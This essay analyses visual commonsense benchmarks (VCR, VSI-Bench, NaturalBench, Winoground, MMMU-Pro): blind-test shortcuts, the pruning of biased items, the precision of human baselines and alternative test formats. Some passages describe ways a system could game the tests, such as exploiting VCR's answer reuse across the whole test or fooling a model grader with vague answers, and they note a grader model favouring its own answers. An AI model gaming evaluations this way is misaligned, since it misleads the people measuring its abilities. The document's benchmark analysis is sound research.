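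MMStar shows why an ordinary blind test isn't enough. It excludes questions that language models could answer without the image, and the remaining questions were reviewed by hand. MMMU-Pro began with a similar filter. Before training, Qwen's blind scores were 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two seemed about equally hard to answer blind. After training, it gained 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions. Filtering with untrained blind models removes questions those models can already answer, but it can't directly detect patterns that a model could learn later, for instance from training data made with the same templates.

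The team trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that processes video, on 10,000 new questions made the same way as VSI-Bench's. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so most of the apparent gain in spatial understanding was available from the text.

### Pruning the exploitable questions

Designers can also use the stress test to reduce the problem. Iterative Bias Pruning deletes the questions with the highest bias scores in batches and recalculates the scores after each batch, much as AFLite does. The recalculation is necessary because deleting questions can create new patterns. For example, if a designer removes many of the questions whose answer is "2", "3" may become the best guess.

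The team built its released test, VSI-Bench-Debiased, using hand-written rules for each type of question rather than the automatic procedure. The rules used only statistics about the answers, such as how close an object's size was to the average for its category. Dishwashers in the data, for example, average 90 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3.4, so a blind model that guesses the average is usually close. The rules removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions. The table shows how the trained LLaVA-Video-7B did on each version.

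| Version of VSI-Bench | Removed | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 54% | – | – | 12.4 |
| Automatic pruning | 54% | – | – | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written rules | 54% | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

The fall in the blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 proves little by itself, since the rules target questions that a blind model can guess. The difference between sighted and blind scores, in the last column, is more informative. Random removal leaves it unchanged, while targeted removal widens it, so the remaining questions depend more on the video. AFLite did not have this effect on SNLI. These rules probably do because they use only information that shouldn't be enough to answer the question.

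The improvement varied across the seven models. The difference widened by 4.3 points for this model and by 6.8 for Cambrian-S, which is built for spatial reasoning, but by at most 2.2 for the other five. This model and Cambrian-S had also started with the highest blind scores. On MMMU, deleting 100 selected questions had no more effect than deleting 100 at random, as one would expect if the test had few patterns to remove.

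Pruning also changes what a test covers. The hand-written rules deleted 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The stress test flagged largely different questions for deletion when it used a language model than when it used a simpler statistical model. The team didn't rerun the stress test on the finished set, so nobody knows how much a model could still learn from its text. Brown and colleagues let the designer decide whether to delete, rewrite or keep a suspicious question.

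VCR would be a good candidate for this treatment. Training BERT on the full training set instead of a small sample raised its blind accuracy on VCR answers by 14 points, which is the kind of gain the stress test is designed to detect. VCR would also still be a large test with half of its validation questions removed. But a text-only filter would miss VCR's other major shortcut, the fit between the picture and the correct option, which models can use even when the question is hidden. Removing that shortcut would require a second filter that uses the picture and the options but not the question.

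## What does a gap to human scores show, and what does closing it show?

In 2018, people scored 85.0% on Q→AR and the VCR team's own model, R2C, scored 44.0%. In July 2024, a leaderboard entry called OV-Grounding also scored 85.0%. These scores are not enough to conclude that models lacked commonsense in 2018 or had acquired it by 2024, partly because the human figure comes from a small sample, and partly because models can gain or lose points on VCR for reasons that have little to do with reasoning.

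### Two hundred questions and ten workers

The human scores in *From Recognition to Cognition* are based on only 200 test questions. Of the two panels of five crowd workers described earlier, one chose answers and the other chose rationales. The majority choice was right for 182 answers and 186 rationales, and for both on 170 questions.

The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ randomly drawn questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the combined human score this is 2.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 5 points in each direction. OV-Grounding was tested on all 25,263 test questions, so its intervals are much narrower.

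| | People, 200 items | 95% interval | OV-Grounding, 25,263 items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q→A | 91.0 | 87.0 to 95.0 | 91.4 | 91.1 to 91.7 |
| QA→R | 93.0 | 89.5 to 96.5 | 92.8 | 92.5 to 93.1 |
| Q→AR | 85.0 | 80.1 to 89.9 | 85.0 | 84.6 to 85.4 |

The two combined scores are identical, but the model could be about 5 points better or worse than the panels would be on the full test. GPT4RoI's 81.6%, from September 2023, was already inside the human interval, so the evidence that a gap remained in 2023 was about as weak as the evidence that it had closed by 2024. Testing the panels on 2,000 questions instead of 200 would have reduced the margin of error on the human score to 1.6 points.

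These intervals cover only the chance involved in which questions the team sampled. They don't cover the choice of workers, and they are for a panel's accuracy, which is usually higher than its members'. If five workers each got 76% of answers right, and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on about 91% of items. But workers tend to get the same confusing items wrong, so the typical worker's accuracy was probably between 76% and 91%. On the sub-questions in *Understanding ME?*, single workers got 89% right and panels of five got 99%.

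Some newer benchmarks instead report the average person's score. For *WOVEN* (2026), a test with four-option questions about image frames, three annotators who weren't authors each answered 990 ordinary items and 1,000 items with altered appearance or geometry. Their mean accuracy was 92.3% on the ordinary items and 98.0% on the altered ones. This is a better baseline for most purposes because it describes an individual and also shows how well people do on the altered items. Few of the altered versions of VCR come with a human score.

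VCR's baseline is fairly typical of its time. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) examined claims that models had surpassed people at understanding text. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. The human scores for six of the ten tasks came from only 100 items each, again with five workers and a majority vote. Tedeschi and colleagues object that people and systems answered different sets of questions, with people seeing as little as 3% of a test. On VCR, people saw 0.8%. The small number of questions is a bigger problem than the small percentage, because a random sample of 200 is about equally precise whether the full test has 5,000 questions or 25,000.

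Pay and practice also affect human scores. Workers on one SuperGLUE task earned $3.60 an hour. Those on several others earned $23.75, trained on 30 examples per task, and could continue only if they did at least as well as the median worker. *From Recognition to Cognition* doesn't report what its ten workers were paid or mention any training. If they were hurried or new to the format, their score of 85.0% understates what people can do.

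### A ceiling that the designers chose

Human scores on VCR are close to 90% partly because Zellers and colleagues aimed for that when they chose λ, the constant in adversarial matching that makes the test easier as it rises. A model that reaches human level on VCR has therefore done so at only one setting of λ. At a higher setting, people might score 97% while the same model gained only a point or two, or the model might gain more than people did. Nobody has published model scores across several values of λ, so the size of the gap at other settings is unknown.

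The setting also determines how many flawed items people face. The answer panel got 18 questions wrong, and the paper doesn't separate errors caused by carelessness, difficulty and flawed items, such as those with a distractor that is also true.

Bad items can favour trained models over people. Tedeschi and colleagues give an example from BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages. The passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, the question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with it, and the official answer is yes. A person who reads the passage carefully will answer no and be marked wrong. A model may give the official answer because it has learned how such questions are usually labelled. On VCR, a score well above 91% on answers could likewise come partly from learning what the writers tended to say.

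### The leaderboard from 2018 to 2024

The table lists some of the main advances on the *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* leaderboard. The last column gives the gap to the human score on Q→AR.

| Date | Entry | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 | 41.0 |
| September 2019 | UNITER-large, ten models combined | 79.8 | 83.4 | 66.8 | 18.2 |
| June 2020 | ERNIE-ViL-large, fifteen models combined | 81.6 | 86.1 | 70.5 | 14.5 |
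| November 2021 | MerlotReserve-Large | 84.0 | 84.9 | 71.5 | 13.5 |
| November 2022 | HunYuan_vcr | 85.8 | 88.0 | 75.6 | 9.4 |
| September 2023 | GPT4RoI | 89.4 | 91.0 | 81.6 | 3.4 |
| July 2024 | OV-Grounding | 91.4 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 0.0 |

More than half of the gap closed in the first ten months, when teams began pretraining models on captioned images. Combining models also helped, since a single UNITER-large scored only 62.8%. Progress then slowed to about 9 points in three years. MerlotReserve-Large, from the institutions that created the benchmark, did not set a record because an entry called VLUA had already reached 72.0% that June. GPT4RoI, which feeds marked image regions into a large language model, gained 6 points over the previous best in under ten months.

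OV-Grounding is the latest and highest-scoring entry on the VCR leaderboard, which lists its team as "Anonymous" and links to no paper or code. No published description of it seems to exist, so its size, its training data and how it handles person tags are unknown. Its score is therefore weak support for a claim that machines have matched people. The claim matters because VCR is prominent enough to have its own entry in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field.

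### General-purpose models

The leaderboard's only entry for a general-purpose model from a leading lab is "GPT4 4-shot", from March 2023. It scored 73.5% on answers, 75.4% on rationales and 56.2% combined. "4-shot" means that the prompt contained four worked examples, in place of training on VCR. The page credits the experiment to "Rowan", presumably Rowan Zellers, and doesn't specify whether GPT-4 received the images.

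The scores don't establish whether GPT-4 had visual information. The best entry labelled as text-only scored 58.4% on answers, and the text-only model that Wang and colleagues trained scored 67.2%. GPT-4 did better than both without being trained on VCR as they were, which suggests that it had some visual information, but a much stronger language model might gain that much from the text alone. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, so its 56.2% is weak evidence about them either way.

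Results for newer research systems are mostly from the validation set, whose labels are public. *Omni-RGPT* (2025) reports 79.9% on Q→AR for a model fine-tuned on VCR. VaCo-13B, from *Vision-Centric Activation and Coordination for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), scored 79.8% without separate fine-tuning on the benchmark. The chat version of *VisionLLM v2* (2024) scored 82.9%, also without "task-specific fine-tuning", though its general training mix could still have included VCR questions. The *VisionLLM v2* paper marks several other benchmarks whose training annotations were used to train its model.

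These validation scores can't be compared directly with those on the leaderboard, which uses the test set. *Omni-RGPT* lists GPT4RoI at 78.6% on validation, 3 points below its leaderboard score. The two figures may come from different versions of the model, or the test questions may be slightly easier. If VisionLLM v2 also scored 3 points higher on the test set than on validation, it too would match the human score.

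*Can Argus Judge Them All?* (Joshi, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) reports VCR scores for small general-purpose models, but it isn't reliable enough to use. Joshi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 79.5% of answers and 75.8% of rationales right with no training on VCR. They say they used the 25,263 test questions, but the labels for those are secret, and the leaderboard has no entry for the model. They also report that LXMERT, a model from 2019, got 70.2% of answers right without VCR training, which would match several systems of the time that had trained on the whole dataset.

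Cost has been another obstacle. *ViCor* (2023) compared its combination of language and vision models with other methods on only 500 VCR items because GPT-4 was expensive to run. A score near 60% on that many items has a margin of error of about 4 points. No full-test score seems to be public for any leading lab's 2025 or 2026 model, so it isn't known whether the models most people now use match the human figure.

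### What a gap leaves open

A 41-point gap shows that a model fails on many items where people succeed, but it doesn't show why. Zellers and colleagues introduced VCR by contrasting people, at over 90%, with the best existing vision models, at about 45% on answers. They took the difference as a sign that vision systems struggle with cognition. Their own appendix suggests a more mundane cause for much of it. It reports what happened when the older visual question answering models got BERT's text representations in place of the simpler GloVe ones:

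| Model | Q→A, GloVe | Q→A, BERT | Q→AR, GloVe | Q→AR, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevisitedVQA | 39.4 | 57.5 | 13.5 | 36.8 |
| Bottom-Up Top-Down | 42.8 | 62.3 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| MLB | 45.5 | 61.8 | 17.0 | 40.6 |
| MUTAN | 44.4 | 61.0 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| R2C | 46.4 | 63.8 | 18.3 | 43.1 |

Using BERT's word representations raised every model's combined score by at least 23 points. MLB, the best of the four older models, ended up 2.5 points behind R2C, which was designed for this task. BERT's representations may carry some commonsense knowledge, but they contain no information about the picture, so at least a third of the original gap to human scores did not measure missing visual reasoning.

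Person tags are another possible cause. *EventLens* (2024) observes that multimodal models such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP could describe an image in detail but couldn't tell which person a VCR tag referred to. Such a model may understand the scene but answer about the wrong person. Better handling of these tags could help explain the jump in 2023, because GPT4RoI was built to connect text with marked regions. But GPT4RoI also used a larger language model than most earlier entries, so the leaderboard can't separate the two effects.

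Familiarity with film may also explain part of the gap between human and model scores. People know that a close-up of a worried face often follows bad news, and they may recognise the film. Models trained mostly on captioned photographs have fewer such shots in their training data. Part of the distance between any score and 100% comes from bad labels, which better reasoning would not fix.

The size of a gap can also change with the material even when the task doesn't. In *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026), which tests whether models can follow changes through a video, people scored 90.5% and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44.4%. Choosing the most frequent answers would have scored 37.8%. The gap was about 29 points on clips recorded in a lab but about 60 on computer-generated clips, where people scored higher and the model scored lower. A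 general failure to track changes wouldn't explain why the gap depends so much on the kind of footage.

To find the cause of a gap, researchers have to change one thing at a time, as the BERT experiment did. To test perception, they could replace each VCR picture with a careful human description. If a model then scored as well as people, the gap had come from its perception of the scene rather than its reasoning.

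### What a matching score leaves open

Psychologists distinguish performance on a test from competence, the underlying ability. The same performance can come from different abilities. *Can you hear me now?* (2020), a Johns Hopkins paper on comparing human and machine perception, cites research on whether people and machines with similar overall accuracy make different errors, have different biases or fall for different illusions. VCR's leaderboard reports only accuracy, so it can't show whether models and people differ in these ways.

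One reason to suspect a difference is that the leading systems had much more practice at this test, from its 213,000 training questions. *Omni-RGPT* reports that GPT4RoI and ViP-LLaVA, second and third on the leaderboard, were both fine-tuned on VCR. *Draw-and-Understand* (2024) did the same with its own model, which reached 80.7%. People's decades of experience with other people could also count as training, but it doesn't teach them how VCR's writers phrase things. Training on VCR can, which may be part of why BERT's blind accuracy rose so much with more training questions.

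Tedeschi and colleagues found that scores on text benchmarks also depend on specialised training. On COPA, where a system picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, systems fine-tuned for the task scored up to 99.4%, while ChatGPT, without such training, scored 58.0%. Current chatbots do far better, but in 2023 near-human scores on these tests mostly came from systems trained for them. A simple way to check this on VCR would be to let workers practise on a thousand items with feedback. If their accuracy on answers rose from 91% to 96%, some of the apparent parity would have come from the models' extra practice.

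A system could also exploit VCR's design in a way that no panel answering 200 questions could. Adversarial matching reuses responses, and each response is correct in exactly one of the items where it appears. The questions and options are public, so a system could process the whole test at once and choose each response exactly once. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right and its errors are scattered at random. About 90% of its wrong choices will then be responses that it has also chosen, correctly, for the questions they were written for. Each clash shows that at least one of the choices is wrong, and the model's confidence suggests which. The remapped tags make repeats a little harder to find, but the other words are unchanged.

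This wouldn't break the leaderboard's rules, because the answer-first rule is its only stated constraint on systems. There is no sign that any entry did it, but nobody outside the OV-Grounding team can check whether that entry did.

A more familiar worry is contamination, meaning that a model has seen test material in training. VCR's test labels have never been released, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them from the web. The validation labels have been public since 2018, which makes validation scores from recent models less trustworthy. A model may also know the films. VCR's training set contains no test films, but plot summaries and scripts of well-known films are widely available online. Since the question writers had read descriptions of the clips, knowing the plot could sometimes reveal the answer. People may remember films too, though hardly on the same scale. Writing new questions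 about films released after a model's training would remove most of this advantage.

The last reason for doubt is that models can use shortcuts within the items. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that the models they tested kept much of their accuracy without the picture or without the question, and concluded that such models "do not exhibit visual commonsense". That conclusion is too strong, because a model can rely partly on shortcuts and still have some commonsense. It was also based on models with combined scores of 54% to 60%, and nobody has run the same tests on a system that scores 85%.

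### The case for taking the score seriously

These doubts are about what might have happened, and a defender of the benchmark can fairly ask for evidence that it did. The test has more than 25,000 questions on 189 films that the training set doesn't include, and almost every answer is unique, so a model can't get 91% right by memorising stock phrases. Teachers infer ability from exam results even though students also use test-taking tricks.

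The known shortcuts also don't seem enough to explain OV-Grounding's score of 91.4% on answers. By the rough calculation given earlier, a system that combined what UNITER could do from the text alone with what it could do from the picture alone would score about 78%. Stronger models may get more out of each partial input, so this doesn't prove that OV-Grounding uses the text and picture together, but it makes a pure shortcut explanation less likely than it was for UNITER.

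How strongly a high score suggests that a model has the ability being tested depends on how easily a model without it could reach the same score. Suppose that 90% of models with the ability would score 85% on VCR, and that 30% of heavily trained models without it would too. An 85% score would then triple the odds that a model has the ability. If 80% of the models without it would score that high, the score would barely change the odds. These percentages are invented, but experiments with reworded or altered items give some evidence of how often models without the ability could score well. OV-Grounding's score would be stronger evidence if the model had also done well on VCR-CS, where changing only the person in the question was enough to make older models fail.

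Exams work for people partly because human abilities tend to go together, so someone who does well on hard questions can normally handle easier ones. Models are less predictable. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on ClockBench, GPT-5.4, read analog clocks correctly only 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Matching the human score on VCR is therefore decent evidence that a model can handle other VCR-type questions, but much weaker evidence of visual commonsense in general.

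An easy next step would be to compare the answer panel's errors with OV-Grounding's. The panel got 18 of its 200 questions wrong, and the model probably got about 17 of the same 200 wrong. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, they would have only one or two questions in common. An overlap of nine or ten would mean that people and the model tend to miss the same questions, either because those questions are flawed or because they are hard for both. Little overlap would suggest that the equal scores come from different strengths. Teams submit their predictions to Zellers by email, so if the panel's votes still exist, he could run this comparison without access to the model.

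## Would other test formats measure visual reasoning better?

Models can gain points on VCR by matching the options to the question's wording or to the picture. Test designers have tried to block these shortcuts by pairing each question with a second picture, adding more options, removing the options, or keeping the test secret. Each change blocks only some of the shortcuts.

### One question, two pictures

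Goyal and colleagues, who had found how often "tennis" was the right answer in the VQA dataset, built a repaired version, VQA v2. They showed crowd workers a question, its picture and 24 similar pictures, and asked them to pick a similar picture where the question still made sense but had a different answer. For example, if the question is whether the man is standing, he might be standing in one picture and sitting in the other.

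On VQA v2, the accuracy of a model trained on the original data and given only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. MCB, the best model that also used the picture, fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. After retraining on all the balanced data, the question-only model scored 43.0% and MCB scored 59.1%. The question-only model still did fairly well because VQA v2 marks each answer separately, so the model can get one picture in each pair right without seeing either.

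Pairing is also difficult. Workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions. It is hard to find a banana that isn't yellow, for instance. For about 9%, the second picture turned out to have the same answer as the first. Pairing would be harder still for VCR, because a different one of the same four choices would have to be correct for the second picture. VCR-CS avoids this problem by changing the person in the question and keeping the picture.

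Even when pairs are perfectly balanced, a model can use shortcuts that combine the question with the picture. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2's training data for simple rules that predict an answer from a few question words and detected objects. They found about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which used both words and objects. One rule predicts "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It was right for 99% of the 291 validation examples it applied to. It fails on a question about the sport field in the background, where the answer is "soccer". The team collected such exceptions into a separate test, and existing models did much worse on it.

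### Scoring the whole group

Group scoring gives credit only if a model gets every question in a set right. Suppose that question $q$ has the correct answer $a_1$ for one picture and $a_2$ for the other. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer, $f(q)$, both times. Since $a_1 \neq a_2$, at most one of the two can be right, and the score on the pair is

$$\mathbb{1}[f(q)=a_1] \times \mathbb{1}[f(q)=a_2] = 0.$$

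On yes-or-no questions, this model gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs. A blind model can get pairs right only by varying its answers at random. If it says yes with probability $p$, it gets a pair right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

One question with two pictures doesn't block the opposite shortcut, ignoring the question. If the options were sentences like VCR's, a model could choose whichever sentence fits each picture best and get the pair right. *NaturalBench* (2024) therefore adds a second question with the answers reversed:

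| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Yes | No |
| Question 2 | No | Yes |

A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer to a question for both pictures, and a model that ignores the question gives the same answer to both questions about a picture, so either one gets the group wrong. Guessing all four answers at random succeeds 6.25% of the time. In the benchmark's own check, a text-only GPT-3.5 didn't beat chance even after training on half of the questions.

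To build the test, the team looked for pairs of captioned photographs that two older image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, matched to the wrong captions. ChatGPT then wrote questions with opposite answers for the two photographs, and two annotators had to agree on each answer. The English set has 7,600 questions with pictures, some of which offer two options other than yes and no.

The newest models in the results table are from 2025. The last column below is the fourth power of the single-answer accuracy, which is roughly the group score we would expect if errors occurred at random.

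| | Single answers | All four right | Expected from scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 68.9 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| People | 97.5 | 92.1 | 90.4 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored well below its expected figure, which suggests that it often repeated an answer when the picture or question changed. o3 shows little sign of this. Its 37-point gap to people on the group score is about what an 11-point gap on single answers would produce when four answers must all be right. o3 may still repeat answers a little, because some groups are harder than others, which should push the group score above the expected figure, as it does for people. Group scores make the remaining errors look larger, so they should be read alongside single-answer accuracy.

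*NaturalBench* also measured how much a preference for certain answers lowers a model's score. For each group, the team adjusted GPT-4o's threshold so that it gave each answer exactly twice, and its group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. GPT-4o evidently often rated the correct picture as more likely to deserve a yes. But the adjustment uses information that a user asking a single question doesn't supply, and it raises the score for random guessing from 1/16 to 1/6.

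A model can have a preference of this kind and still get a good average score. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (2026) separates cases where something is conserved from cases where it isn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.3% on the first and 43.9% on the second, and GPT-5 scored 91.5% and 35.8%. People scored above 98% on both. A tendency to answer that nothing has changed would produce this pattern, so the scores don't fully support the paper's title. The models may be reasoning badly, or they may be giving a default answer when unsure.

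### Matching captions to pictures

*Winoground* (2022) uses pairs of pictures and captions instead of questions. Each item has two pictures and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". The model scores how well each caption fits each picture, and it gets the item right only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. A model that scored at random would get an item right one time in six.

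Both captions contain the same words, so a model can't solve an item by checking which words fit the picture. For years most models did no better than chance. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports 69.75% for GPT-4.1, compared with 85.5% for people.

They argue that the usual score is too strict. Suppose a model scores the first picture 0.9 with its own caption and 0.7 with the other, and scores the second picture 0.5 with its own caption and 0.6 with the other. The model fails the item because it prefers the wrong caption for the second picture. But if each caption must go with exactly one picture, the correct pairing has the higher total, 1.4 against 1.3. GPT-4.1 reached 91.38% when scored this way, which they describe as the first result above human performance.

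This comparison is unfair to the people, whose 85.5% comes from the stricter score. Nobody has reported what people would score under the easier one. The easier score also has a higher chance rate, 1/2 instead of 1/6, because it relies on each caption fitting only one picture. As a share of the possible gain over chance, GPT-4.1's score rises from 64% to 83%, which matches people's result under the stricter score. The new score shows that GPT-4.1 could rank the pairings better than its original result suggested, but a model usually sees one picture at a time and can't work out its caption by elimination.

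Winoground is a fairly limited test of commonsense. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which only 19.5% of the items needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. In the original paper, people got 92.9% of the groups in the "symbolic" category right but only 41.2% of those that depend on pragmatics, meaning what a phrase conveys in context. The second figure is consistent with 7 correct out of 17, so it is very imprecise. Still, people seem to disagree most about the answers to the items closest to VCR's subject.

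### Ten options, and questions inside the picture

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps multiple choice but is meant to make guessing harder. Yue, Zheng and colleagues gave MMMU's college-level questions to four language models without the pictures, ten times each. They dropped any question that at least three models got right more than half the time. They then raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, using GPT-4o to propose new ones, Claude 3.5 to filter them and people to review the result. For the last version, annotators took a photo or screenshot of each question on a screen, so that the model receives the question and options only as part of an image.

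These are some of the scores from 2024:

| | MMMU | MMMU-Pro, 4 options | MMMU-Pro, 10 options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 |
| Random choice | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |

A lower chance of guessing correctly explains about half of GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from four options to ten. If it knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 64.7% with four options and about 59% with ten. It scored 54.0% with ten, so the new options also led it to abandon some correct answers it had chosen before. Either its knowledge of those answers was weak, or a few of the new options were defensible.

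Adding more options doesn't necessarily reduce the cues in them. MMLU-Pro made the same change to MMLU, a text benchmark, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. That is 19% of the possible improvement over chance on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro. They also report 51% on MMMU-Pro from the options alone, but this may be too high. They pooled the two ten-option versions, which contain the same questions, so a random split could have put one copy of a question in the training half and the other in the test half.

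Putting the question inside the image mostly tests reading. VILA-1.5-40B fell almost to chance, presumably because it couldn't make out the text. A model that can read the screenshot has the same words and options as before, including any shortcut they contain. Yue and colleagues see the format as a test of combining sight and reading. That is useful for judging how a model handles screenshots, but it has little to do with inference about a scene.

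Current models have little room left to improve on MMMU-Pro. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% on its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro*, which uses the four-option version, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first at 90.6% in September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. These scores are higher than those given for the best human experts, which are 85.4% with ten options and 88.6% with four. However, no expert took MMMU-Pro, and Yue and colleagues estimated the human scores from the experts' earlier work on MMMU. In the Stanford tests, GPT-5.1 could also answer almost half of the four-option questions without the pictures.

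### Letting the model write the answer

Free-text questions give a model no answer options to compare with each other, with the question or with the picture, which removes VCR's best-documented shortcuts. Zellers and colleagues decided against free text in 2018 because the automatic metrics of the time were poor. Those metrics mostly counted shared words or phrases, while a current language model can recognise that two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

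Chandak and colleagues call their version of this "answer matching". The tested model gets the question without options and writes an answer. A second model compares that answer with a reference answer. This is easier than judging an answer with no reference, since the second model doesn't have to solve the question itself.

They measured how well each method agreed with the true correctness of a model's free-text answers, using Scott's π:

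$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both graders mark half of the answers correct, $P_e$ is 0.5. A π of 0.26 then means they agree on 63% of answers, and a π of 0.97 means they agree on 98.5%.

For hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, software can check the answers exactly. These were the results for Qwen2.5-7B's answers:

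| Grading method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 as grader | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 as grader | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, with no options shown | 0.07 |

In 85% of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer without seeing the options. Judging each option separately gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50% against 52%, but often credited the model for different questions, so similar total scores don't show that two formats measure the same abilities.

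The comparison favours answer matching somewhat. The matcher grades the same answer that the software checked, while multiple choice requires the model to attempt the question again. A model that solves a problem only half the time will often get a different result on a second attempt, whatever the format. Comparing two free-text attempts would show how much this inconsistency contributes to the low 0.26. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because random variation would produce errors in both directions, and these errors were heavily in one direction.

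Two of the researchers hand-graded answers to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The better matchers agreed with the two researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. The change of format lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20% across the models, and on both benchmarks it moved some models several places in the ranking. Grading didn't make testing more expensive, because the models wrote shorter responses when they had no options to work through.

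Those results cover text questions with one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions because they were too vague without the options or had several right answers, and they removed the most in subjects such as law, psychology and history. VCR would probably lose an even larger share. For example, someone could reasonably say that [person4] is pointing because he is answering the server's question, or because the pancakes aren't his. A grader with one reference answer might reject both. Listing several acceptable answers would help, but someone has to write them, and the list for a "why" question would rarely be complete.

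Free-text answers also don't stop models from guessing from the question. The question-only model that scored 48.2% on the original VQA dataset was given no answer options. An open-ended test still needs paired pictures or a blind test.

### How far to trust a model grader

Graders without a reference answer tend to accept too many wrong answers. In the hand-graded sets, over 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers marked as right. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could deliberately fool a matcher, for example by giving several answers or one vague enough to fit anything. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores to help identify models that do well only with the grader.

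Rankings seem to be more stable than individual grades. Chandak and colleagues got nearly the same ranking with three different matchers. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which used a model to grade five free-text visual benchmarks, also got the same ranking with three graders. This second result is weaker evidence because the paper compared only a handful of small models, and only a quite poor grader would reverse large differences between them.

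### Unusual pictures and explanations

A test can also use scenes that are unlikely to have appeared in models' training data. WHOOPS!, from 2023, tests whether models can interpret strange synthetic images. *Visual Riddles*, by Slobodkin, Maimon and colleagues (2024), later introduced 400 puzzles about generated pictures, each with a small clue that changes the answer. In one example, the model must choose between two chairs. The upholstered one looks more comfortable, but it is missing a back leg. Models have to write the answer and explain it.

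People solved 82% of the riddles, and they could use search engines and Google Lens, a tool for identifying things in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in the main experiment, solved 40%. The models tested are from 2024, so we can infer little about current models from their scores.

The human ratings make it possible to check a model grader on visual explanations. With the reference answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 87% of responses. Without it, agreement was 52%, and since the sample was mostly half right and half wrong answers, that is close to tossing a coin. Even with the reference, the grader was kind to its own model:

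| Who answered | Correct according to people | Correct according to Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | 34 | 38 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 15 | 21 |
| InstructBLIP | 13 | 20 |
| People | 82 | 78 |

The model acting as grader raised its own score by 13 points and the other models' scores by 4 to 7, and lowered people's scores by 4. Changing the grader alone shrinks the gap between people and the best model from 42 points to 25. Chandak and colleagues saw no such self-preference in their matchers, perhaps because short factual answers leave less room for judgement than paragraph-length ones.

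Slobodkin and colleagues also made a multiple-choice version, with wrong options taken mostly from mistaken answers that people or models had written for the same riddle. This avoids a problem with VCR, where the distractors belong to other pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 38%, slightly less than its 40% on the open version, even though guessing would give 20%. Some of the wrong options were probably its own earlier mistakes, which would partly explain the low score. GPT-4o, which the team added later, scored 55%.

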